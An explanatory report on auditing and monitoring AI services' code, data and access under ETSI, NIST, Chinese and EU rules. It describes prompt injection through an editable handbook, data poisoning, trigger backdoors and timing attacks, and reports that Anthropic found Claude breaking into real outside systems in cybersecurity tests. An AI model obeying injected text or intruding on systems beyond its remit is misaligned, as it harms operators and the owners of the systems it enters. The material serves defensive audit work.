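# Auditing and monitoring the code, data and access of AI services

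## What an audit of an AI service examines

An AI service is a model that a provider offers to users over a network, together with the software, data, accounts and machines that run it. Chat assistants are AI services, and most companies that build on a large language model rent one as a service. Few organisations have the chips, data and engineers to train and run such a model themselves, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues point out in *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of 120 security studies.

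A security audit of an AI service is a structured check of the service and its provider against stated criteria, over a stated period. The auditor tests controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct security failures, such as a rule that two people approve every new model file. Monitoring is the continuous collection and analysis of records from the running service. Audits and monitoring both cover the service's code (its software and model files), its data, and the people and programs with access to the service.

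### One request, from question to log

Suppose an employee signs in to a company's internal assistant with a user account and asks how many days of leave carry over into next year. The assistant, an application that the company's own developers wrote, searches the staff handbook for relevant passages. Other software has already cut the handbook into passages, turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and built an index of those lists. Cesarano and Monperrus note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that a company can refresh such a collection at any time without changing the model.

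The application then assembles the prompt, a single text containing the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), the question, the handbook passages, and often earlier conversation and the results of other programs. Developers want their instructions to outrank the user's question, and the question to outrank anything in the handbook. According to Zhou and colleagues, nothing in current models enforces that ranking, because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Someone who can edit the handbook can therefore insert an instruction to the model, an attack called prompt injection.

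The prompt goes to the provider's gateway along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the calling application. The gateway checks the key, enforces usage limits, applies content rules and counts tokens for billing. Behind it, inference software loads the model file, which holds the numbers (weights) learned in training, and computes an answer. To save money, it processes requests from many customers in one batch and keeps intermediate results that several requests share. Researchers have exploited this sharing to infer other customers' prompts from the timing of replies.

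The answer goes back to the employee or triggers an action in another program. As it runs, the service writes a time-stamped log of who asked what, which passages the search returned, which tools the model called and what failed. Providers can later use this runtime data for training.

How much of this path an auditor can examine depends on who runs each part. With a public service, the provider controls the model, the inference software and the gateway, and the customer controls only the application. In a private deployment, common in finance, healthcare and government, the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes resellers whose gateways forward requests to upstream model providers. These gateways typically don't disclose which model answered and may silently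 drop part of a long conversation, and a customer could not tell from its own logs which model was used or whether anything was dropped.

### How the model file comes about

Providers collect training text from web crawls, outside data feeds and internal systems, and the contents of any of these sources can change without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a new routing rule in the collection software can change the make-up of a dataset even when the sources and the training code stay the same. People or programs then attach labels and preference rankings, and other software filters the text and removes duplicates. Training on this data produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, which the developers adjust through further training on example answers and human preferences. Finally, they package the model, often rounding its weights to lower precision so that it needs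 fewer computing resources to run, and release it to a registry, a store from which other machines fetch it.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a model into 32 stages. A new stage starts wherever the possible attackers, the exposed files or the means of reaching those files change. Engineers often lump together training on example answers and training on human preferences, but the paper separates them because different people can corrupt each one. A dishonest data curator can corrupt the examples, while corrupting the preferences takes a dishonest rater or someone who trains the model that scores answers. Rounding the weights is also a separate stage. A model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently after rounding, so an auditor who tests it before rounding is not testing the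 file in service.

Every step depends on software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, each with documented production use, and counted their dependencies. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. There may be no company that runs this exact combination, but such software is so large that nobody audits it by reading the code.

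Code, data and access all matter at each step:

| Step | Code | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Login software | Account records | Whose account it is and what it may open |
| Search and prompt assembly | Application, search software | Handbook passages, system prompt | Who may edit either of them |
| Gateway | Gateway software, routing rules | Text of the request | API keys, limits on use |
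| Inference | Inference software, model file | Intermediate results that customers share | Who may replace the model file |
| Log | Logging software | Log entries | Who may read or delete entries |
| Data collection | Crawlers, import software | Source copies, labels | Curators and labellers |
| Training | Training scripts and libraries | The finished dataset | Who may start or change a run |
| Packaging and release | Conversion tools, model file | Records of origin | Who may sign and publish |

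### Checks on code, data and access

Code here means the software packages, settings, model files and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run). Security specialists call any file that goes into the service, including a dataset, an artifact. Auditors compare the software with public lists of known vulnerabilities, read the licence terms, and check that each component passed the approval required by the provider's policy. Model files count as code because loading one can run a program. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on the public hub Hugging Face with hidden code that would run on any machine that loaded them. A supply chain attack is one that reaches its victims through a component or tool they trust.

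Auditors can look up a component's vulnerabilities only if they know the component is there. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including those nested inside other components at every level. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients and adds entries for each component's licence and hash. Agencies of the G7 countries published a version for AI systems in May 2026. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also describes the models, datasets and supporting hardware. SecurityWeek reports that the agencies made none of it mandatory.

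A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so anyone with the published hash can tell whether their copy is the original. The hash gives little protection if an intruder can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature helps in that case because only the holder of a secret key can produce it for that file, and anyone can check it.

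With ordinary software, an auditor can sometimes go further by rebuilding the program from its source and checking that the result is the same file. Training does not repeat exactly, so auditors cannot check a model this way. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that checking a model's hash cannot show whether the model came from the procedure in its paperwork. The check confirms that this is the file the provider released, but the auditor needs other evidence of how the model was trained.

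Data checks cover the training sets and labels the model learned from, as well as the handbook passages, system prompts and stored conversations it reads while it works. These checks concern the data's integrity, which *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, defines partly by where the data came from and partly by the absence of unexpected changes. The guide recommends hashing datasets and having each person who revises the data sign the new version. It also recommends tracking provenance, a record of where an artifact came from and what people did to it, in a signed ledger that accepts only additions. Cryptographic methods can make tampering with such a ledger or a log detectable.

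Data poisoning means planting harmful records in data so that a model trained on them, or supplied with them, misbehaves. A hash cannot reveal records planted before it was computed, because it shows only whether the data has changed since then. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, acknowledges that developers who train on public data will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It recommends that they record at least the data's source and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned web page, the developers can check whether and when they copied it.

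The auditor checks what each account is allowed to do and what it actually does. This covers people as well as service accounts, machines, API keys and AI agents that have their own access. The auditor judges permissions by the principle of *least privilege*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as limiting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum their tasks require. The leave assistant needs to read the handbook but not salaries. If it can read salaries, one injected sentence may be enough to extract them.

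Checking permissions alone will not expose a stolen password, because the thief has the same rights as the owner, so somebody also has to look at how the account behaves. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), a term the research firm Gartner coined in 2015, is software that learns from logs what is normal for each account and flags departures from it, often with a score. For example, an engineer's account would stand out if it downloaded the whole model file for the first time, at three in the morning. The user might be a thief or the engineer working to a deadline, so a person has to investigate. Even a low false positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that a detector flags, can swamp a security team with alerts, because nearly all the events in a log are harmless.

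Code, data and access are working categories, and others divide the field differently. ETSI, for example, arranges its requirements by phase, from design through development, deployment and maintenance to end of life. Some things also fall into more than one category. A system prompt is an application setting and a text that an intruder can alter, and only certain staff should be able to edit it.

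### Audit, monitoring and evaluation

NIST's glossary entry *audit* describes a systematic, independent and documented process that measures evidence against criteria. NIST's entry *security audit* adds detecting breaches and recommending changes. Unlike an audit, monitoring continues for as long as the service runs. In NIST's entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk.

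A company may have a rule that people who leave lose their accounts within a day. An auditor in March might pick thirty people who have left since September and compare their leaving dates with the account records. Monitoring would raise an alarm on the night someone signs in to a former employee's account. The audit would come too late to stop that break-in, but it can find a fault in the monitoring itself, such as an alarm that nobody reads.

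People use the word "audit" for several activities in AI, and Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, warn that they misunderstand one another as a result. Some auditors examine the service, while others examine the provider's internal controls. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, similarly distinguishes technology-oriented from process-oriented audits and argues that a workable procedure needs elements of both. Security audits seem clearly to need both, because the model file may change after an auditor scans it, and a sound written approval procedure does not prove that anyone followed it.

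The choice of auditor also matters. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders put little trust in a company's internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors are more independent but usually see less. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes three levels of access: internal teams can inspect training pipelines and datasets, trusted third parties get documents and controlled access, and outside researchers can only send inputs and study the outputs. Most of the checks on code and data, such as computing a file's hash, are impossible from outside because the auditor cannot obtain the files.

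Developers separately evaluate a model's abilities by running it on benchmark questions, mostly before release. Fairness audits grew out of field experiments in social science. In one that Mökander recounts, researchers sent employers similar résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. A well-known dispute about fairness in AI concerned COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, and the developer answered that it satisfied another definition of fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the criteria.

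A security auditor would have asked whether anyone had altered the COMPAS program or the case records, and who could have done so. A model can be fair and accurate even if thieves have the keys to the service it runs on. Evaluations are still useful for security, because odd behaviour may be the only visible sign that a model has been poisoned or swapped. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use.

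Claims about how well these checks work rest on several kinds of evidence. A standard shows what its drafters agreed to ask for. A certificate or an attestation report (an independent auditor's written opinion on an organisation's controls) shows that an auditor found certain controls in place, but does not measure how many attacks get through. Mathematical proofs cover every attacker that fits their assumptions, but a real service may not meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments measure how well the checks detect attacks that the researchers chose. In their sample of the literature, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers had tested defences on production services at less than half the rate of attacks, so laboratory figures for defences call for some caution. Field measurements can establish how common a weakness is, and surveys can establish what respondents are willing to report.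 Case reports describe how a breach unfolded, but they do not show how often such breaches happen or how many a control has prevented.

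## What the standards and laws require

Most of the criteria for auditing an AI service come from standards that no law obliges a provider to follow. The main European one is ETSI EN 304 223, a standard on baseline security for AI adopted in December 2025. It grew out of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). In the standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do before it can claim to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw conflicting standards, but that deadline never applied to the companies that run AI services. A company has to follow the standard only if a law or regulator relies on it, or if a customer writes it into a contract.

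The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties enforced by fines, but most of its security rules concern "high-risk" systems and will not apply before December 2027. In China, a national standard with numerical pass marks is formally a recommendation, but the authorities use it when providers register their services.

### Who has to do what under the ETSI standard

The standard has 13 principles, each with detailed provisions, and assigns most of them to particular roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator builds the model or system into its own infrastructure or maintains it there. A data custodian controls who may use the data and looks after its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The company with the leave assistant is both developer and operator, because its own staff wrote the application and run it. Its personnel department is presumably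 the custodian of the handbook. The firm that trained the underlying model is another developer.

An auditor first has to determine who holds each of these roles, because many duties apply to only one role. For example, only developers have to publish hashes, and only operators have to keep logs.

### Code and model files

ETSI requires developers, operators and custodians to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on one another (provision 5.2.1-1). They must also have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure the assets and to manage versions. ETSI lets them choose the format and lists CISA's page on software bills of materials only as background reading, so a provider could conform with a well-kept spreadsheet. That would be hard to maintain for a stack with anywhere near the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted in their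 reference stack.

Developers who make model components available to others have to release cryptographic hashes for them (5.2.4-1.2). A customer who only sends requests to a hosted model has no files to check against the hashes. ETSI doesn't mention digital signatures, so a developer can conform without protecting against an intruder who replaces both a file and its hash.

Under the ETSI standard, an operator may use a badly documented or badly secured model or component, but must justify the choice in writing and share the document with users. ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification. The operator and developer must also assess the risk and introduce controls to reduce it. The standard requires either of them to carry out due diligence when working with an outside provider, but only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard.

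ETSI requires developers to put every model, application and system through a security assessment before release. It recommends, but does not require, independent testers. It also recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing it again. Because this retesting is only recommended, a provider that replaces the model behind an existing service could call the change an update and skip the new assessment. An auditor would then have to decide whether the replacement counted as a release.

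SP 800-218A, published by the US standards institute NIST, adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general framework for secure software development. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it identifies the model artifacts that are critical for security and describes good practices for protecting them. One task is to analyse training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it. SP 800-218A is guidance, and developers can adopt parts of it.

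China's standard, GB/T 45654, goes further than ETSI by requiring providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger (CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2026). ETSI requires threat analysis and security testing but doesn't mention backdoors by name. Under the Chinese standard, providers must also regularly audit the security of the development framework, code and other components they use, and fix the vulnerabilities they find.

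### Training data, prompts and the Chinese pass marks

For training data from public sources, ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2). It only recommends recording the address of each copied page and the date and time of copying (5.2.4-2.1). A developer could arguably meet the requirement by writing that its crawler gathered public web pages during 2025, but that record would not help trace a poisoned page.

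The provisions on prompts are hard to reconcile. Developers must create an audit trail that covers the operation and management of models, datasets and prompts over their whole life (5.1.2-3). Yet a later provision only recommends a log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works (5.2.4-3). A trail that covers the management of prompts would seem to need a record of changes to them, so an auditor and a developer could reasonably disagree about whether the log is required.

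ETSI also requires developers, custodians and operators to check and clean data and inputs, and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It does not specify a method. The *AI Data Security* guide from the NSA, CISA and their partners recommends specific techniques, including hashes, signed revisions and a ledger that accepts only additions, but none of its advice is binding.

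GB/T 45654 took effect on 1 November 2025. Unlike ETSI, it sets numerical pass marks, which limit the share of "illegal and unhealthy" material. This category includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy.

| Check | What the provider or assessor samples | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before collection and again after it | A random sample of unstated size | At most 5% objectionable | Main text |
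| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Filtered training data, by software | At least 10% of the volume of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
| Records for data the provider collected itself | At least 1,000 items | Every item has a collection record | Appendix |
| Answers from the model | A sample of its output | At least 90% acceptable | Main text |

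A "source" can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is objectionable, the provider may not collect from it, or may not train on what it has already collected. The provider then filters all the data. A sample of 4,000 items checked by hand can contain up to 160 objectionable ones and still pass. The pass mark for the software check is higher, presumably because people notice problems that keyword lists and classifiers miss. The appendix that describes these two checks is "for reference", so they carry less weight than the 5% limit.

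These figures measure what the data contains, not whether anyone has tampered with it, so a poisoned record that reads like an ordinary paragraph would count as acceptable. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, and CSET mostly translates it as "safety" because the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not sabotage. The rule on collection records probably helps most against poisoning. Under it, the assessor looks for details such as a timestamp and a source for each item in the sample, which ETSI only recommends recording.

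Standards labelled GB/T are recommended, while those labelled GB are compulsory. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a recommended standard becomes obligatory in practice once regulators refer to it in their enforcement measures. GB/T 45654 states that it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The binding rules behind it are the Interim Measures of 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* treats an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document that makes those measures more specific. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

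### Access and logs

ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and identify suitable measures for APIs, models, data and training pipelines (5.2.2-1). It leaves the choice of measures to them and does not mention multi-factor sign-in or approval by two people. A developer who offers an API to outsiders must apply controls against attacks through it (5.2.2-2). The standard gives the example of limiting how often a customer may call the model, which slows attempts to reconstruct the model from its answers or to poison it.

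Developers also have to separate the environments for development and tuning from everything else, using technical controls that enforce least privilege. Non-public training data may be kept only in those environments. Another provision limits the AI system's own permissions on other systems to what its function needs and requires a risk assessment of those permissions.

China's standard is stricter about the people who label data. Providers must train and test labellers before authorising them, and must be able to withdraw that authorisation. Labellers may not review their own work. For safety-related labels, at least one reviewer must approve every item. If the reviewer is honest, this protects against the dishonest rater in the lifecycle model by Batzolis and colleagues.

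ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and repairs (5.4.2-1), but only recommends that they analyse the logs to detect anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2). An operator can therefore conform without ever reading its logs. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, monitoring a model's internal states and watching its performance for sudden or gradual change. An auditor working from the ETSI text can criticise an operator for lacking the monitoring that would catch a stolen password on the night it is used, but cannot fail the operator for it. The standard also sets no minimum period for keeping logs.

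Other texts call more firmly for someone to review the records. The draft controls in NIST (2026), an outline for securing predictive AI, include event logging and reviewing, analysing and reporting on audit records. GB/T 45654 requires providers to monitor the model's inputs continuously for injection attacks, data theft and similar attempts, and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The AI Act also has rules on monitoring and logs, but their purpose is somewhat different.

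The European Commission and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, both publish the AI Act online article by article. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people to identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, to follow how it performs after release, and to monitor it in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, comes with a minimum list of entries:

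- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

For all other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. A log that records a system's decisions in detail might satisfy Article 12 without showing who signed in as an administrator or copied the model file. A provider that designs its logs around Article 12 alone may therefore omit entries that an auditor investigating access would want and that a security team needs most.

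Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. The period has to suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer, but other laws, especially data protection law, can override the minimum. Deployers also have to monitor the system's operation according to its instructions. If they identify a serious incident, they have to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a deployer keeps logs for only six months and discovers an intrusion eight months after it began, the records of the first sign-in may already be gone.

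### Cybersecurity under the AI Act, and when the rules apply

*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements cover code and data more directly than ETSI's general duty to withstand attacks, but the article includes no test for when protection is "appropriate".

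The terms also cause difficulty. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an adversary caused them. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A provider could present a published "robustness" result as evidence for either requirement, so the auditor would have to check what the researchers did.

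European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and the relevant one is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is forecast for January 2027. The standard is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a technical or organisational measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. The ETSI standard is separate and refers to the AI Act only as background.

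The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Older guides often still give August 2026. The leave assistant would probably fall outside these rules, but they would apply to the same company if it used a model to rank applicants.

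The rules also exempt high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore put a recruitment tool into service in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and not be required to have these logs or security measures in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

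The same regulation links the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under both laws and meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider must deal with accuracy and robustness separately.

The EU AI Act's duties on the most powerful models already apply. *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that harm from them could spread widely across the EU market. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to run adversarial tests on them, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends that protection to the model's entire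 life cycle where appropriate. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a page by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the 2026 changes did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

A provider can use a code of practice to show that it complies. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter call the code a voluntary tool, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* reports that the chapter covers cybersecurity, physical security and insider risks, and aims to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. A provider that prefers another method must persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

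The 2026 regulation also gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. The office can order operators to give it access to a system, make them preserve data and documents, and appoint independent auditors to assist it. Operators that refuse an inspection or an information request face periodic penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day.

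### The texts compared

Two international standards apply to the organisation more than to any particular service. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for managing AI, including its effects on people. Under both, an organisation assesses its own risks, compares its chosen controls with a list in an annex, and justifies leaving out any control on that list. Companies can be certified to either standard, but two certified companies may run quite different checks.

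ISO/IEC 27090, a newer standard published on 14 October 2026, describes security threats specific to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and reduce them (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is meant for organisations of any size. It gives guidance, so an auditor can use it to choose questions but has less basis for failing an organisation against it.

| Text | Force in December 2026 | Code | Data | Access |
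|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary, in force | Inventory, hashes, security tests | Origin of public data; exact source and date only advised | Least privilege, API limits, logs; analysis only advised |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary guidance | Secure development, protection of model artifacts | Checks for poisoning and tampering | Protection of model files |
| NIST overlays | Voluntary, unfinished | Vulnerability scans, integrity, provenance | Input checks, provenance | Least privilege, log review |
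| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Voluntary, open to certification | According to the organisation's risk assessment | Likewise; 42001 adds controls for AI data | Likewise; mainly 27001 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Voluntary guidance, new | Threats to models | Threats to training data | Model theft |
| *AI Data Security* guide | Advice | Little | Hashes, signatures, provenance ledger | Access by sensitivity of data |
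| GB/T 45654 | Recommended, used in registration | Code audits, backdoor checks | Numerical pass marks, collection records | Separate environments, rules for labellers |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Protection against poisoned components | Protection against poisoned data | Automatic logs, kept at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Law, already applies | Adequate security for the model | Not specified | Covered by the general security duty |

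### Does AI need its own controls?

These texts differ on whether to write new controls for AI or adapt the ones that organisations already use. The UK government argues for a dedicated code because AI "has distinct differences to software", citing examples such as data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and different ways of managing data. ETSI adopted the argument almost word for word. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also publishes a separate catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix.

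ETSI's provisions on recording the origin of public data and re-running evaluations address risks that an ordinary security checklist might overlook. Suppose someone poisons a public web page, and a developer's crawler copies it a week later. Nobody has broken into the developer's systems, the file matches its hash, the crawler had permission to fetch it, and the developer's software has no known vulnerability. The developer could pass every item of a conventional audit with the poisoned page still in its data. Prompt injection can also arrive through a channel that works as intended, such as a handbook that the assistant is supposed to read.

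NIST prefers to extend SP 800-53, its existing catalogue of controls, which US federal agencies have to use. *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that AI security depends heavily on the underlying computer systems, that many organisations already run these controls and know how to assess them, and that AI needs "methods similar to those required for any type of software". NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* adds that the plan responds to feedback from a workshop. With a separate catalogue for AI, an organisation that already has a team, a budget and an annual audit for SP 800-53 would have to run a second system alongside the first.

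NIST's tool for this is an overlay, a set of adjustments to existing controls for a particular use. NIST starts from its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and matches each attack and its countermeasures to controls in the catalogue. It then identifies which of these controls an organisation should already have, assuming the organisation runs NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case, including some that the baseline already contains. In NIST's outline, least privilege applies to services, models and pipelines as well as to users. The outline allows changes to a control's requirement, to the values that an organisation fills in, or to the explanatory discussion. All eleven examples in its summary table add discussion, and vulnerability scanning also gets new values, but none changes the requirement.

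Those examples support NIST's view that much of AI security is ordinary security with better explanations. But they are only illustrations, and they concern predictive AI, such as forecasting machine failures or screening applicants. NIST also invites suggestions for controls that the catalogue lacks. ETSI describes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. Many of its provisions, such as keeping an inventory, restricting access, publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and preparing for incidents, would suit any software company. The abstract of ISO/IEC 27090, quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, describes threats specific to AI but adds that established practices "remain essential".

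The disagreement thus seems to be largely about who will use the text. An overlay suits a bank or government agency that already has hundreds of controls in place. A start-up that has not implemented NIST's moderate baseline would get only the additions to it, and would probably find ETSI's self-contained list easier to follow. Neither ETSI's standard nor NIST's explanation of its approach includes breach figures showing that one method protects services better. For the poisoned web page, the most important question for an auditor is where the data came from. ETSI's standard has a provision for that, and the NIST outline proposes using the catalogue's existing control on provenance.

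For now, ETSI's work has the practical advantage of being finished. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January 2026 outline moved the target to the quarter ending in June. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and still offers only that outline. The update was a change of name to follow an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed federal departments and agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

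NIST plans to release the volume on generative AI after the one on predictive AI, and to cover agents last. An auditor of a chat assistant therefore has no NIST overlay to work from yet. The attacks that the overlays have to cover are also changing. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its attack taxonomy that focuses on AI agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December. The January outline still relies on the 2025 edition.

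## What certificates and independent reviews show

An auditor can't measure compliance with a requirement to repair known vulnerabilities until someone decides which systems it covers, how quickly staff must make repairs and which records would show that they did. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists the evidence to inspect for each control in the industry body's AI Controls Matrix. A companion document covers companies that use AI services.

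### From requirement to finding

Control AIS-07 in the matrix calls for a process to repair vulnerabilities in applications. Suppose a provider's policy gives its engineers seven days to repair a critical one. The auditor and the provider first agree on the scope, meaning the systems to examine and the period, say January to June. The seven-day deadline is the criterion. The auditor obtains a list of every critical vulnerability the provider recorded in those months (the population) and draws a sample from it. To test the control, the auditor compares the date when someone opened the repair ticket for each sampled vulnerability with the date when the repaired software went into service.

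A repair that took nineteen days is an exception because it missed the deadline in the provider's own policy, which is the criterion in this example. The auditor asks what went wrong, checks whether other repairs had the same problem, and decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to change the auditor's overall conclusion, called the opinion. Because the criterion comes from the provider's policy, a provider that allowed ninety days could repair its software far more slowly and have no exceptions.

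For secure development (AIS-04), the guidelines call for a "representative sample" of models but, unlike China's standard for training data, set no minimum number. They do require the auditor to obtain a complete inventory of the models that the provider developed or changed during the period. The auditor also has to compare this inventory with training logs, code repositories and deployment records, because a model missing from the inventory can't be sampled.

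In its own investigation in 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that came from tests with internet access and included a fourth case. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further case of similar or worse severity.

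### The same control at a provider and at a customer

The provider and the customer hold different evidence, so an auditor tests the same control differently at each. The table shows one control for each area, based on the provider guidelines and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

| Control | What the auditor inspects at a model provider | What the auditor inspects at a customer |
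|---|---|---|
| Code: repairing vulnerabilities (AIS-07) | Scanning schedule, repair deadlines, lists of components, a sample of repair tickets and patch logs | Security reviews of AI applications, vendors' warnings and the customer's response, checks on plug-ins |
| Data: validating inputs (AIS-09) | Filters against manipulated prompts in any language or medium, results of simulated attacks, changes made afterwards | Filters suited to the customer's own application, results of its own simulated attacks |
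| Access: securing APIs (AIS-08) | Who may use each model, how the provider manages keys, protection against injection and model theft | How the customer manages and authorises its keys, risks from the software behind the API |

At the company with the leave assistant, the auditor could ask to see where the developers keep the API key and what happened after the provider's last security warning. The auditor could also plant an instruction in a test copy of the handbook and check whether the filters stop it. AIS-09 covers what reaches the model while it runs, so passing that test wouldn't show that the provider's training data was clean.

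Under another control (A&A-02), a customer's auditor confirms that the customer doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits. The provider's auditor collects any outside reports and checks that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. This check matters because a genuine certificate may cover the office network and billing system but not the machines that hold the model. ETSI also keeps assessment separate from its baseline requirements, in a specification on conformity assessment (TS 104 216).

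### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

A SOC 2 report is an attestation report by an independent accounting firm, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to TechInformed's account of the AICPA's rules, it covers controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The auditor always examines security, and the company chooses which other subjects to add. The company also writes the system description that the auditor examines.

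In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. If the company has a sound rule for closing the accounts of people who leave, and the means to carry it out, the control can pass even if nobody has left yet. A Type II report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked, for instance by sampling leavers' accounts. The report lists the tests and any exceptions found, but the overall opinion can be favourable despite them. Customers who read only the opinion may therefore miss a problem in a control they depend on.

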